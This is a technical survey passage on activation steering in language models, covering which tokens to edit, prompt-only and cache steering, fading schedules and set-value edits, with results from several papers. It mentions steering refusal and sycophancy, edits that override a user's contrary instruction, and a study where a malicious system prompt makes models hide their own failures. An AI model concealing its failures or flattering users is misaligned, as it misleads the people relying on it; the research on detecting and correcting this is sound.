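The researchers computed the steering vectors from the same sentences, using a form of linear discriminant analysis. For each tense or aspect, they multiplied the average state by the (pseudo-)inverse of the covariance matrix, which reduces the weight of dimensions that vary a lot among sentences of that kind. They then scaled the result to length 1. At each generation step, starting with the last prompt token, they added a multiple of this vector to the final position at one layer.

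The researchers tried this on three tasks. In the first, the model wrote a sentence of its own choice. In the second, the prompt gave two examples of a sentence being repeated, and the model had to repeat a third. In the third, the examples changed the tense or aspect of a sentence, and the model had to do the same to a new one. To score an output, they ran it through the model again without edits and classified it with the probes. Efficacy is the share of outputs that had the target property and passed checks for repetition and missing verbs.

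| Free sentences | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 94% | 96% |
| Aspect | 66% | 51% |

The other two tasks were harder because the examples in the prompt called for a different form from the edit's target. Efficacy on them ranged from 18% for aspect to 73% for tense. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, since the researchers searched over layers and strengths and reported the best setting for each task. Efficacy also doesn't measure changes of topic. In one free-sentence example, Llama wrote about a sunset without the edit and about a 25-year-old vegetarian when steered towards the present tense.

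Klerings and colleagues then varied the position of the edit. They examined three examples qualitatively for each of the two tasks with example sentences in the prompt, so the results can suggest an explanation but cannot establish how often it holds. The table gives the two cases they print in full. In both, Llama is steered towards the past, and without an edit it writes "It is snowing."

| Tokens edited | Repeating "It is snowing." | Changing "It was snowing." to the present |
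|---|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt sentence | It was snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt sentence | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| End of the prompt sentence | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Final prompt token | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Final token at every generation step | It was a day | It was a year |
| Generated token before the verb | It was snowing. | It was snowing. |
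| First generated verb token | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| All generated verb tokens | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |

Editing the verb in the answer had no effect, even though the verb shows the tense. This is probably because the model picks each word from the state at the token before it, so an edit at "It" can still change the verb, but by "is" the model has already chosen it.

By contrast, the model has to attend to the verb in the prompt to copy it. Editing all of that verb's tokens worked but editing only the last one did not, so a test of single positions would miss the effect. Editing the verb didn't help when the task was to change its tense, and Klerings and colleagues suggest that this takes more complex processing than copying. The printed example has a simpler explanation. The prompt verb was already in the past tense, so pushing it further towards the past did not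 counter the instruction to use the present.

The 94% and 96% results came from editing at every generation step, which has its own row in the table. In both examples, this schedule produced the past tense but dropped the mention of snow, while a single edit at the right token changed the tense and kept the rest.

### Concepts spread over a whole answer

There is no such token for a concept like verse. A poem differs from prose in its word choice, rhythm and line breaks from beginning to end, and a single next-word prediction shows little of the difference. A test for a diffuse concept can instead score a whole response y to a prompt x:

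log P(y | x) = Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose changing one part of the model raises the log-probability of each word in a 200-word poem by 0.02. Each word becomes only about 2% more likely, which is easy to overlook. Over the whole poem, the increases in log-probability add up to 4, which makes the poem about 55 times as likely.

In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) use long responses to choose which parts of the model to edit, typically attention heads. They start from contrasting prompts and answers, such as a request for verse and one for prose, estimate how much of the difference each head carries, and steer only the heads that carry the most. They tested refusal, style and sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts) in three models, and report that a small set of heads chosen this way steered better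 than heads chosen by probes. As with tokens, the heads where a probe can read a concept may not be the ones the model uses to express it. The work is a preprint, and choosing the heads doesn't determine when to edit them, because each head operates at every token.

A head's contribution can also depend on the token. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on how models infer rules from examples, identified one type of head from its effect at the last item of each example and two other types from their effects at the final token of the prompt.

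A concept that is spread over many tokens may still respond to a single direction, but that direction may not capture the whole concept. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), an unreplicated preprint, compares refusal with sycophancy. It reports that a sycophancy vector steers the model strongly but captures only part of the internal state behind the sycophancy that prompts induce. For each behaviour, about 4% of the candidate connections between model components were enough to carry the steering effect, but reconstructing the effect took a broader set of the state's coordinates for sycophancy than for refusal. These results concern how sycophancy is spread within the network, not how it is spread over the answer.

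### When the probe and the edit use different tokens

Klerings and colleagues trained on pooled states but edited one token at a time. Pooling changes the effect of a given edit strength. Suppose a probe with weights w reads the sum of N hidden states divided by √N. Adding a vector d to one state moves the reading by (w·d)/√N, while adding it to all of them moves the reading by √N(w·d). In a 16-token sentence, these shifts are a quarter of w·d and four times w·d. A set-value edit to one token that treats the pooled probe as a single-state probe will appear to reach its target, but it will move the pooled reading by only a quarter of the intended amount.

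A probe trained on the sum of several tokens' activations can also give the wrong direction for editing one of them. For example, a model might encode the past tense along (1, 0) at the auxiliary verb and along (0, 1) at the main verb. A probe on the sum can use w = (1, 1) and classify every sentence correctly. If we edit the auxiliary along w, half of the change in the probe's reading comes from the second dimension, which doesn't encode tense at that token. The edit is then weaker than the change in the reading would indicate, and the change along the second dimension may disturb something else.

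A related problem is that a probe trained on final tokens, such as full stops, has an offset suited to those tokens. If neutral nouns read 5 on the same scale, a set-value edit with a target of 2 will lower their readings by 3, even where no correction was needed. Additive edits are less prone to this problem because people usually choose the strength by looking at the output rather than the probe's scale.

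A direction found at one kind of token can still work at another. The sentiment directions of Tigges and colleagues came from adjectives but also mattered at commas, and the pooled tense directions reached 96% when applied at the final position. But transfer can also fail badly, as in Othello-GPT, where a direction reverses its meaning from one token to the next.

It is safer to train the probe on the tokens that the edit will change, with labels for what the model is about to write. For tense, each training example would be the hidden state just before a verb, labelled with that verb's tense. Patching at the same position can then show whether the model uses the direction there. During generation, the next word is not certain to be a verb, so the edit also needs a rule for when to apply it. For a diffuse concept, the training states should come from throughout the answers, because a probe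 trained only on the last tokens may learn what a finished poem looks like and be little help in writing the next line.

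## Editing once, in the prompt or at the start of the answer

Researchers make one-time edits to a few prompt tokens during the prefill, to the cached keys and values after the prefill, or to the last prompt token and perhaps the first few tokens of the answer.

### Three ways to make the edit

To edit prompt tokens during the prefill, a person picks the positions in advance, such as the first two and last two tokens. At the edit layer, the software adds αv to the hidden states at those positions. It then switches the edit off before the model writes the answer, so the edit affects the answer only through the cache.

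A cache edit comes slightly later, after the model has processed the prompt as usual. The software adds one vector to the stored key and another to the stored value at a single token, usually in every layer. The edit doesn't affect any hidden state until a later token attends to the changed entry.

An edit at the start of the answer begins at the last prompt token. With a length of one, it changes only that token and acts directly on the first word of the answer. With a length of five, it also changes the first four generated tokens and acts directly on the first five words, so the software has to keep it on for four decode steps. A prompt edit acts directly on the first word only if it includes the last prompt token.

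### Training a vector for a few prompt tokens

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train vectors specifically for prompt tokens. They presented the method, PrOSV (prompt-only steering vector), at ICML, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference. The model must answer an ordinary request while working in an unrelated concept. For the concept "biochemical compounds and their effects", the request in one training example is to name the colours people associate with Christmas, and the target answer compares the reds and greens to pigments in a biochemical pathway.

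Each concept has 72 such examples. Bao and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and train the vector with the language-modelling objective, which raises the probability the edited model assigns to the target answers. They apply the edit at one layer, to the first p and last s tokens of the prompt.

They also train the strength α together with the direction v. People usually choose the strength afterwards, by generating hundreds of answers for every vector and scoring them. Training both at once is delicate, because the edit depends on their product. If one training step changes α by Δα and v by Δv, the edit αv changes by

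Δα·v + α·Δv + Δα·Δv

Bao and colleagues want each of these terms to stay moderate in size however large the hidden state is. They use the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients, so the size of each step depends mainly on the learning rate. The last term is then about as large as the product of the two learning rates, so that product must stay constant as the hidden state grows. For a hidden state of n values, they make the learning rate for α proportional to √n and the rate for v proportional to 1/√n. The starting values scale the same way. With n = 4,096, for example, α might start at 128 and each entry of v at around 1/64, so the entries of the edit start at about 2.

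The theory gives only these proportions, and Bao and colleagues find the constants by trial. Starting from a larger v helped vectors applied only to the prompt in most settings, but did not help vectors applied to the whole sequence. This fits the idea that a vector has to be stronger when it acts at only a few tokens.

### Which prompt tokens to edit

Bao and colleagues compared positions using ten concepts for each of three models. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, addressing the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a single low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 gets 1.0 overall, although its ordinary average is 1.5.

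| Tokens edited | Gemma2-2B, overall | Gemma2-9B, overall | Qwen2.5-32B, overall | Qwen2.5-32B, concept only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence (prompt and answer) | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1.58 |
| First four of the prompt | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Last four of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| First two and last two | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
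| First four and last four | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.30 |

Editing the whole prompt made the answers express the concept most strongly but gave the lowest overall scores. The prompt tokens also contain the user's request, and Bao and colleagues suggest that a vector trained at all of them shifts the model's attention from the request to the concept. Editing only four tokens leaves most of the request intact.

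They also offer an explanation for why the two ends differ. The first tokens of a chat prompt mostly mark its format, and later tokens attend little to them, except for the marker that opens the text. Edits there do little damage but also convey little of the concept. The last tokens come directly before the answer, so edits there affect it strongly, both conveying the concept and doing damage. This explanation fits the results, but it came after them.

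The scores in every row are somewhat inflated, because each is the best from a grid of training settings. A row's concept score and overall score may also come from different settings. The prompts were very short, averaging 21 tokens for Gemma2-2B, 17 for Gemma2-9B and 13 for Qwen, so an edit to eight tokens covers more than half of an average Qwen prompt.

A larger test used settings fixed beforehand on three development concepts. It ran on AxBench, a benchmark for this kind of steering, with 500 concepts for the Gemma models and 100 for Qwen. The overall scores show how much of the improvement comes from the edit's position and how much from training its strength.

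| Method | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence, strength chosen afterwards | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Whole sequence, strength trained | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| First two and last two prompt tokens, strength trained | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Written instruction | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |

On Gemma2-2B, training the strength added 0.073 to the score and moving the edit to the prompt added 0.022. On Qwen, the two changes added similar amounts, 0.121 and 0.130. A written instruction asking for the concept still scored slightly higher than the prompt-only vector on Qwen and much higher on Gemma2-9B. With a different training objective, which teaches the model to prefer the target answer over a neutral one, the prompt-only vector's score rose to 1.102 on Qwen, higher than the instruction's, but reached only 0.905 on Gemma2-9B.

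GPT-4o mini both wrote the target answers and judged the results, so it may favour answers that resemble its own. This bias would affect all the trained vectors alike, so it matters more when comparing them with written instructions.

### What the edit costs in accuracy

Bao and colleagues then gave the steered models arithmetic word problems from tinyGSM8K, a shortened version of the GSM8K benchmark. The prompts average about 1,000 tokens. The table gives the share of correct answers and the overall steering score, averaged over 50 concepts, for vectors trained with the language-modelling objective.

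| | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no edit | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Accuracy, written instruction | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Accuracy, prompt-only edit | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| Accuracy, whole-sequence edit | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Steering score, written instruction | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| Steering score, prompt-only edit | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.04 |
| Steering score, whole-sequence edit | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

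The whole-sequence edit nearly destroyed the models' arithmetic. It changes the state at every digit and operator the model writes, and one wrong digit can spoil all the steps after it. The prompt-only edit affects those states only through the cache. With it, Qwen got 78.2% of the problems right, compared with 6.6% under the whole-sequence edit, but this was still nearly 19 points below the unedited model. The two edits differed less on tinyMMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where Qwen fell from 74.0% to 58.4% with the prompt-only edit and to 41.1% with the whole-sequence edit.

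Bao and colleagues tested whether the whole-sequence edit was simply too strong by cutting its strength to 80% and 50%. They compared accuracy on the two benchmarks with the steering score on prompts that explicitly told the model to avoid the concept. The weaker edits did not resolve the trade-off between accuracy and steering, and prompt-only vectors balanced the two better. Full-strength whole-sequence edits were still the best at overriding the user's contrary instruction, at least when trained with the preference objective. They may be the right choice when the concept must survive a hostile prompt and accuracy matters little.

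### Why long prompts weaken the edit in smaller models

In the two Gemma models, the prompt-only vector scored well below the whole-sequence vector on these 1,000-token prompts, although it had scored higher on short ones. Bao and colleagues expected this because the edit covers only four tokens, which make up a fifth of a 20-token prompt but 0.4% of a 1,000-token prompt. Unless later tokens attend strongly to the edited entries, those entries receive a much smaller share of the attention in the longer prompt. A whole-sequence edit avoids this problem because it acts on every new token, however long the prompt is.

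Qwen's prompt-only vector scored higher than its whole-sequence one, 1.04 to 0.75, even though Qwen had the same four edited tokens in the same long prompts. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's ability to include the concept without making the answer worse, whereas the whole-sequence edit lowered answer quality. Perhaps larger models are better at finding the few relevant tokens in a long text, but the three models come from two families and differ in more than size.

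Written instructions scored highest in all three models, and they too appear only in the prompt. So even the smallest model can carry a concept through a long prompt when the concept is given in words. The average instruction was 93 tokens long, far more than four, and models learn during training to find and follow instructions. Nobody has shown whether the length or the training matters more.

### Can a vector made for every token be reused?

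Bao and colleagues say that applying an existing steering vector only to the prompt doesn't work without further effort, for two reasons. First, the best directions differ. A vector applied at every token can act as a constant added to each new state, while a vector in the prompt has to produce keys and values from which later tokens will retrieve the concept. Second, a strength that suits 150 tokens will usually be too weak for four, so the search for a good strength starts again for each vector.

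Zhu and Zhu nevertheless got good results with Prefix Steering, which applies untrained vectors to only one to five tokens. Their method and the behaviours they chose help reconcile the findings. They made their vectors from hidden states at the final prompt token, where their edit begins, and selected the strength on tuning examples. They steered broad behaviours such as refusal and politeness. Bao and colleagues note that untrained vectors, made by subtracting two averages, control broad behaviours fairly easily but do badly on specific content such as biochemical compounds. On AxBench, such vectors scored only 0.297 for Gemma2-2B and 0.322 for Gemma2-9B, even with whole-sequence edits.

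### Editing the last prompt token and the first few words

Zhu and Zhu tested Prefix Steering on Qwen3 (1.7B and 14B) and OLMo 3 (7B and 32B). Three of their five tasks concern the character of an answer: refusing harmful requests, writing positively and writing politely. For each of these three, they subtracted the average state over 100 negative examples from the average over 100 positive ones.

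They used two kinds of edit, the additive edit and COAST. COAST rotates the hidden state until it makes a chosen angle with the steering vector, without changing the state's length. As in a set-value edit, the size of the change depends on the current state, but the target is an angle rather than a probe's reading. Among the states that meet the target, COAST picks the one that disturbs other features least, judged by how activations normally vary.

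For each model and task, Zhu and Zhu used 50 examples to choose the layer and strength that gave the strongest control while keeping at least 80% of the unedited model's score on a general test. For the three tasks on character, that test was MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite judged whether the answers showed the behaviour, without being shown which method had produced them.

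Editing only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that came from editing every token, and usually preserved more accuracy. Zhu and Zhu studied refusal in OLMo 3 7B more closely by varying the length of the edit. A short edit gave most of the control, and each extension added a little more while the loss of accuracy grew. Raising the strength partly made up for a shorter edit. Strengthening the every-token edit increased refusals only slightly and reduced accuracy a lot.

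In some settings, however, full steering gave stronger control. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and one of the two formatting tasks, so a person who can ask for a polite answer has little reason to edit hidden states. Steering did better on refusal and the other formatting task.

Two features of this unreplicated comparison may favour the short edits. The vectors came from the last prompt token, but full steering applied them at thousands of generated tokens, where the concept may have a somewhat different direction. The only additive strengths tested were 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical length of a hidden state. If 0.1 is too weak for full steering and 1 is too strong, a good value such as 0.3 was not tested. A finer grid would help the short edits too, but full steering probably has more to gain because its errors accumulate over the whole answer.

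### An answer format that appears after the reasoning

Refusal is a weak test of how long an edit lasts, because the outcome is largely determined once the model writes "Sorry". The formatting tasks are a stronger test. The model solves a competition mathematics problem from MATH-500 and may write up to 4,096 tokens, but the format applies only to the last line. That line must read "The answer is" followed by the answer, either in LaTeX's \boxed{} command or in plain text.

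Zhu and Zhu made the vector from 50 problems. For each problem, they recorded the state at the final prompt token with and without an instruction to use the format, then averaged the differences. They chose the layer and strength on another 50 problems and tested on the remaining 400. The judge accepted an answer only if the required sentence was its final line.

Brief edits at the start still affected how the models wrote the last line, after the reasoning in between. Prompting worked well for the boxed format but less well for plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that this is because models already tend to box mathematical answers, so following an instruction to use plain text requires them to depart from that tendency. Steering did better than prompting on the plain format, even though its vector came from the effect of a written instruction. One possible reason is that a person can increase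 a vector's strength directly, whereas the effect of an instruction depends on how strongly the model responds to it.

It's harder to see how the text alone could carry this effect. No opening word commits a model to leaving out a box a thousand tokens later in the way that "Sorry" commits it to refusing. However, the edit might make the model write plainer prose with less LaTeX throughout, and a final line without a box would then follow naturally from the text. Swapping the text and the cache between edited and unedited runs would show which of them carries the effect, and this would be a good task to try that on.

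### Changing the cache directly

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, edit the stored keys and values instead of the hidden states. Their main aim was to make small models reason step by step before answering. They built pairs of prompts with the same worked examples, ending with the same question. The examples include reasoning written by GPT-4o in one prompt and give only the final answers in the other.

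The model processes both prompts, and the researchers record the key and value at the last token in each layer. Averaging the differences over all pairs gives a key vector Sᵏ and a value vector Sᵛ per layer. To steer a new prompt, they let the model fill the cache and then change the entry at one token:

K′ = K + cᵏSᵏ

V′ = V + cᵛSᵛ

Because cᵏ and cᵛ are separate strengths, this edit can change how much attention a token receives independently of what the token contributes, unlike an edit to the hidden state. If cᵏ is 0, cᵛ is 6 and a head gives the edited token 5% of its attention, the edit adds 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 times Sᵛ to the head's output. This result is exact only while the queries and the other cached entries stay the same, as they do in the first layer.

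Changing the cached keys and values of the last prompt token comes too late to affect the first word of the answer, because the model has already computed the state from which it picks that word. Belitsky and colleagues therefore append a neutral token, such as a line break, to the prompt. The edited entry then lies one position before the end of the prompt, so the model can use it when predicting the first word.

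They claim that this design eliminates the amplification that makes ordinary steering unstable. When someone edits a hidden state at layer 10 and again at layer 11, the second edit changes a state that already contains the effect of the first. The model never recomputes cached entries, so changing a token's entry at layer 10 doesn't change its entry at layer 11. The software can therefore edit all layers at once without the changes accumulating at that token.

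The claim is too strong for later tokens. A new token attends to the edited value at the first layer, which changes its hidden state. That changed state enters the second layer, where the token attends to another edited value, and so on through the layers. The model also caches the new token's keys and values, which now contain part of the effect, and later tokens attend to them. Cache steering does avoid adding a new edit at every decode step, but the effect of the single edit can still grow as the model generates text.

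### What cache steering achieved

The main test covered 24 combinations of six models, with 360 million to 8 billion parameters, and four benchmarks. When the models always picked the most likely word, cache steering beat the unedited model in 20 combinations. It beat contrastive activation addition, applied during generation, in 19, and the written prompt "Let's think step by step" in 13. Most of the differences were small. One of the larger gains was for Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where accuracy rose from 74.32% to 79.27%.

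When the models sampled their words at random, as chatbots usually do, cache steering outperformed the unedited model in only 14 of the 24 combinations. On GSM8K it did so for only one of the six models, which is odd for a method meant to induce reasoning. When the models always chose the most likely word, the step-by-step prompt beat cache steering on GSM8K for four of the six models. For Qwen2-0.5B, the prompt raised accuracy from 17.44% to 24.94%, while cache steering raised it to 18.04%.

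Cache steering worked better on the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. On a subset of the MATH benchmark, it raised accuracy from 66.22% to 73.63%, while the step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy to 62.68%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, cache steering and the prompt each raised accuracy from 40.40% to 44.95%, and using them together raised it to 47.98%.

The edit clearly changed how the models wrote, whatever its effect on accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's answers grew from an average of 156 tokens to 297, compared with 175 for the step-by-step prompt. Belitsky and colleagues also made vectors for five styles of reasoning and tried each on 20 questions with a 360-million-parameter model. The numbered-steps and if-then styles each appeared in 95% of answers, and reasoning by analogy in 90%. Stating a strategy first appeared in 35%, and labelling premises and inferences in square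 brackets in 15%. The successful styles have recognisable openings, such as "Step 1" or "Just like", so the edit may only have needed to trigger the first few words.

Belitsky and colleagues describe the method as robust to the choice of strength. With Llama-3.2-1B on ARC-Challenge, accuracy peaked at 55.0% with a value strength of around 6 and fell below 52% beyond 8, compared with 53.67% for the unedited model. Changing the number of prompt pairs moved accuracy between 53.1% and 55.7%. These changes are small compared with the collapse that an overly strong edit to the hidden states can cause. But the method's whole gain on this model and benchmark was 1.4 points, so the choice of settings affects accuracy about as much as the edit does.

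Cache steering was also faster, taking about 10 milliseconds per token compared with 15 for ordinary steering. Adding one vector takes almost no arithmetic, so the gap probably comes from how the software interrupts each decode step, and better software could shrink it.

Bao and colleagues tried the method on their own task with Qwen2.5-32B. It scored 0.180 overall, which they compare with 0.919 for a trained whole-sequence vector. The two scores come from different sets of concepts, and they did not tune the key strength of 0 or the value strength of 6 for the task. Other untrained vectors also do badly on AxBench, so the low score may be due more to the lack of training than to editing the cache.

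### Starting strong and fading out

A schedule can weaken the edit gradually instead of stopping it abruptly. Zhu and Zhu compared both approaches on OLMo 3 7B. Let t be 0 at the last prompt token, 1 at the first generated token and so on, and let c₀ be the initial strength. The table gives the strength at each step and the total over 512 edited tokens, in multiples of c₀.

| Schedule | Strength at step t | Total |
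|---|---|---|
| One token | c₀ at t = 0, then 0 | 1 |
| Five tokens | c₀ for t < 5, then 0 | 5 |
| Linear fade | c₀ · max(1 − t/K, 0) | (K + 1)/2, if K is at most 512 |
| Exponential fade, τ = 128 | c₀ · exp(−t/τ) | 126 |
| Constant | c₀ | 512 |

The linear fade reaches zero at step K, and τ sets the speed of the exponential fade. With Zhu and Zhu's τ of 128, the exponential fade halves the edit's strength after about 89 tokens and leaves 37% of it after 128.

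Constant steering and the other policies gave stronger control than the short edits in several settings but did not consistently improve both control and accuracy. Zhu and Zhu do not identify either fade as an improvement over constant strength. Of the short edits, the one-token edit generally preserved more accuracy than the five-token edit but gave less control.

This doesn't settle whether a gradual ending is better than an abrupt one, because the two edits also differ greatly in total steering. From the same initial strength, the exponential fade adds about 25 times as much in total as the five-token edit. A fairer test would use a fade with τ at about 4.5, which would add the same total as five tokens at full strength.

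The comparison also included Dynamic Activation Composition, which Scalena, Sarti and Nissim introduced in 2024. This method often fades the edit, but without a fixed timetable. At each step, the model predicts the next word once without steering and once with strong steering. The method measures how far the two predictions differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and uses that number as the strength, up to a fixed maximum. Early in an answer the predictions tend to differ, so the edit is strong. Once the text shows the concept, the two predictions may be much the same, and the strength drops towards zero. Unlike in a fixed fade, the strength can rise again if the text drifts away from the concept, but the extra predictions add computation to every step.

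## Editing at every generation step

An edit applied at every step can stay effective in long texts because its effect on later tokens doesn't depend on attention to a few cached entries. But each new token is also affected by everything that earlier edits have changed, and if the edit is too strong, the model can get stuck repeating itself.

### The generation loop

These steps generate an answer with a cache and an edit at layer L.

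1. Run the prompt through the model and store every token's keys and values. If the schedule includes the last prompt token, edit its state at layer L during this pass.
2. Pick the next token from the last layer's output and add it to the text. Stop if it is the marker that ends the answer, or if the answer has reached its length limit.
3. Run the new token through layers 1 to L.
4. Compute the edit from the resulting state h and replace h with h′.
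5. Run h′ through the remaining layers and return to step 2. Each layer, below and above the edit, stores the new token's key and value as it goes.

Programmers usually implement step 4 as a hook, a function that the software calls whenever a chosen layer produces its output. A set-value edit needs only a single pass, because the probe can read h before the next layer starts. An edit that needs readings from several layers at once takes more than one pass. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) steers selected neurons across many layers, so it runs each token twice. The first pass only records the neurons' activations. The second starts from the same token and the same cache, applies the edit, picks the next token and updates the cache. If the first pass also updated the cache, later tokens could read an unedited copy of the token from it.

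### The same hook with and without a cache

Suppose a hook edits the last position in each forward pass through a layer. With a cache, the first pass processes the whole prompt, so the hook edits the prompt's last token. Each later pass processes one token, which the hook also edits. The cache keeps the keys and values from the layers above the edit, so each new token attends to the edited versions of all earlier tokens the hook changed.

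Without a cache, every pass processes the whole text so far. The hook edits only the newest token, and the software recomputes all the earlier ones without an edit. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used software library, explains the cache as a way to avoid repeating the same computations. With this hook, the repeated computations differ from the original ones, because an earlier token was edited when it was the newest and is not edited now.

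The table lists the tokens whose edited states can influence the model's choice of the full stop after "very bland" in the dessert example.

| The hook edits | With a cache | Without a cache |
|---|---|---|
| The last position in each pass | "were", "very", "bland" | "bland" |
| Every position in each pass | "The desserts were very bland" | "The desserts were very bland" |

An edit strength chosen with the cache off may be too high with it on, because earlier edits then stay in the cache and add to the effect. Scoring a finished text can also change which tokens are edited. If a researcher runs a 200-token answer through the model in one pass, a last-position hook edits only the 200th token, although it edited every token during generation.

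A probe at the edit layer can't detect the mistake, because earlier edits at that layer don't change the probe's readings on a fixed text. The mistake does change the next-token probabilities, so a simple test is to compare them on the same text with the cache on and off. They should match apart from rounding. The fix is to make the gate depend on a token's position in the whole text instead of its position in the current pass.

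### What repetition adds

With a single edit layer, the fiftieth generated token receives αv once, just as the first did, so the vectors don't add up in the hidden state at that layer. But the fiftieth token can attend to more edited tokens in the layers above, and it follows more text that the edits have shaped.

The first layer above the edit shows how the direct edit and the earlier ones combine. Let q be the new token's query and k an earlier token's key, both as they would be without edits. Leaving out normalisation and position encoding, an edit adds αW_Q v to the query and αW_K v to the key, where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. If both tokens have the edit, the attention score is

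(q + αW_Q v)·(k + αW_K v) / √d

If the earlier token lies in an unedited prompt, its key stays at k. Compared with such a token, every edited token gains

g = (α q·W_K v + α² W_Q v·W_K v) / √d

and its attention weight grows by a factor of e^g relative to the prompt's. A past one-time edit produces only the first term, because the new token's query has no edit. The squared term comes from repetition. If the two terms are 0.2 and 0.3 at some strength, the factor is about 1.6. At twice the strength they are 0.4 and 1.2, and the factor is about 5. The model would then attend much more to its own answer and less to the prompt. (With negative terms it would do the opposite. If every prompt token also has the edit, g is the same for all tokens and cancels out.)

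This calculation is simplified, but attention does seem to contribute to the damage. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik argue in *Don't Lose Focus* that steering degrades reasoning and retrieval mainly because it changes the match between queries and keys and draws attention away from important tokens. Their method restricts the steering so that attention to a small set of these tokens stays the same.

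Vitenko found that, with the text held fixed, earlier edits had almost no effect when they covered about one token in a hundred. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) reports a clear effect in a different setting. The researchers steered the models' hidden states while the models read fixed passages about visits to several zones, then turned steering off before the models made a choice. The cached states still influenced the choice, and in tests on seven models the effect generally grew with the number of steered visits. Most of the effect came through the cached keys in Llama-3.1-8B and the cached values in Qwen3-14B, so neither is negligible in general.

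Repeated exposure adds to the cached effect, but in the same preprint, one strong exposure generally had a larger effect than six weak ones with the same total strength.

Editing even one token can change a later choice without changing the token in between. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), an edit just before a model wrote a number changed the number from 17 to 15. The first digit was the same in both runs, so the edit must have affected the second digit through the cache, where it had changed only the keys and values at the edited position in layers 30 to 35. Putting the unedited states back into the cache restored 17. The model preferred 17 by 0.39 in log-probability before the edit, and 15 by only 0.03 after it.

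The generated text then adds to the edit's effect. After three cheerful sentences, even an unedited model would probably continue cheerfully, so the same edit starts from a state already closer to the target.

### Additive and set-value edits as the text changes

Suppose the target reading for a sentiment probe is +3, and the reading at the first edited token is −2. A set-value edit then adds 5 to the reading. An additive edit with its strength chosen to add 5 makes the same change at this token if its vector lies along the probe's direction.

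A few sentences later, the text has become more positive and the unedited reading is +2. The set-value edit now adds only 1, while the additive edit still adds 5 and overshoots to +7. Later, the model has to quote an angry customer, and the reading falls to −6.

| Reading before the edit | Set-value edit adds | Reading after | Additive edit adds | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
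| +2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| −6 | 9 | 3 | 5 | −1 |

The additive edit is too strong where the text already fits the concept and too weak where the text conflicts with it. Raising its strength to 9 would bring the last row to the target but push the second row to 11. Lowering it to 1 would bring the second row to the target but leave the other two far below it.

A set-value edit can also lower the reading. With a target of +3, it would subtract 2 from an unedited reading of +5 and make a naturally enthusiastic passage duller. Someone who wants a reading of at least +3 can switch the edit off whenever the unedited reading is +3 or higher.

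### What a correct reading leaves uncontrolled

A set-value edit controls one number at one layer. If another concept has a probe with weights u, the correction changes that probe's reading by

(c − r(h)) (w·u) / ‖w‖²

Suppose an edit moves the activation along w = (1, 0), the direction for the target concept, and a second concept, such as formality or politeness, has direction u = (0.6, 0.8). Because the directions overlap, changing the target concept's reading by 5 also changes the second concept's reading by 3. An edit applied at every step also shifts the second concept at every token that needs a correction.

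Some side effects don't come from this overlap. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) found that steering Qwen3-32B's summaries towards toxicity also made their sentiment more negative, but steering for sentiment didn't noticeably change toxicity. The product w·u is the same in both directions, so overlap alone can't explain the difference. Braun and colleagues point out that toxic text is usually negative, but most negative text isn't toxic. Because this relationship is in the text itself, a correct reading at the edit layer doesn't prevent side effects of this kind.

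The reading also doesn't show whether the layers above are overshooting or whether attention has moved away from the source text. A single target may be wrong for many tokens, a problem Herbster and colleagues encountered.

### A fixed coefficient and two projection-based edits

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compared three edits on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B. It tested whether each edit could restore honesty or compassion when a malicious system prompt instructed the model to hide its own failures or dismiss people in distress.

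For each trait, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the averaged hidden states of answers with and without the trait, using 50 training scenarios. The resulting direction, scaled to length 1, is v̂, and the projection of a token's hidden state h onto it is ρ = h·v̂. Projections below the classifier's decision boundary, m, count as misaligned.

*Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient* (SwFC), the additive edit, adds αv at every token, where v points along v̂ and is as long as the average gap between the two kinds of answers.

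*Steer-to-Target-Projection* (StTP) is a set-value edit with a condition. If ρ < m, it moves the projection to

s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺

where μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation for the aligned answers. If ρ is at or above m, the state stays as it is.

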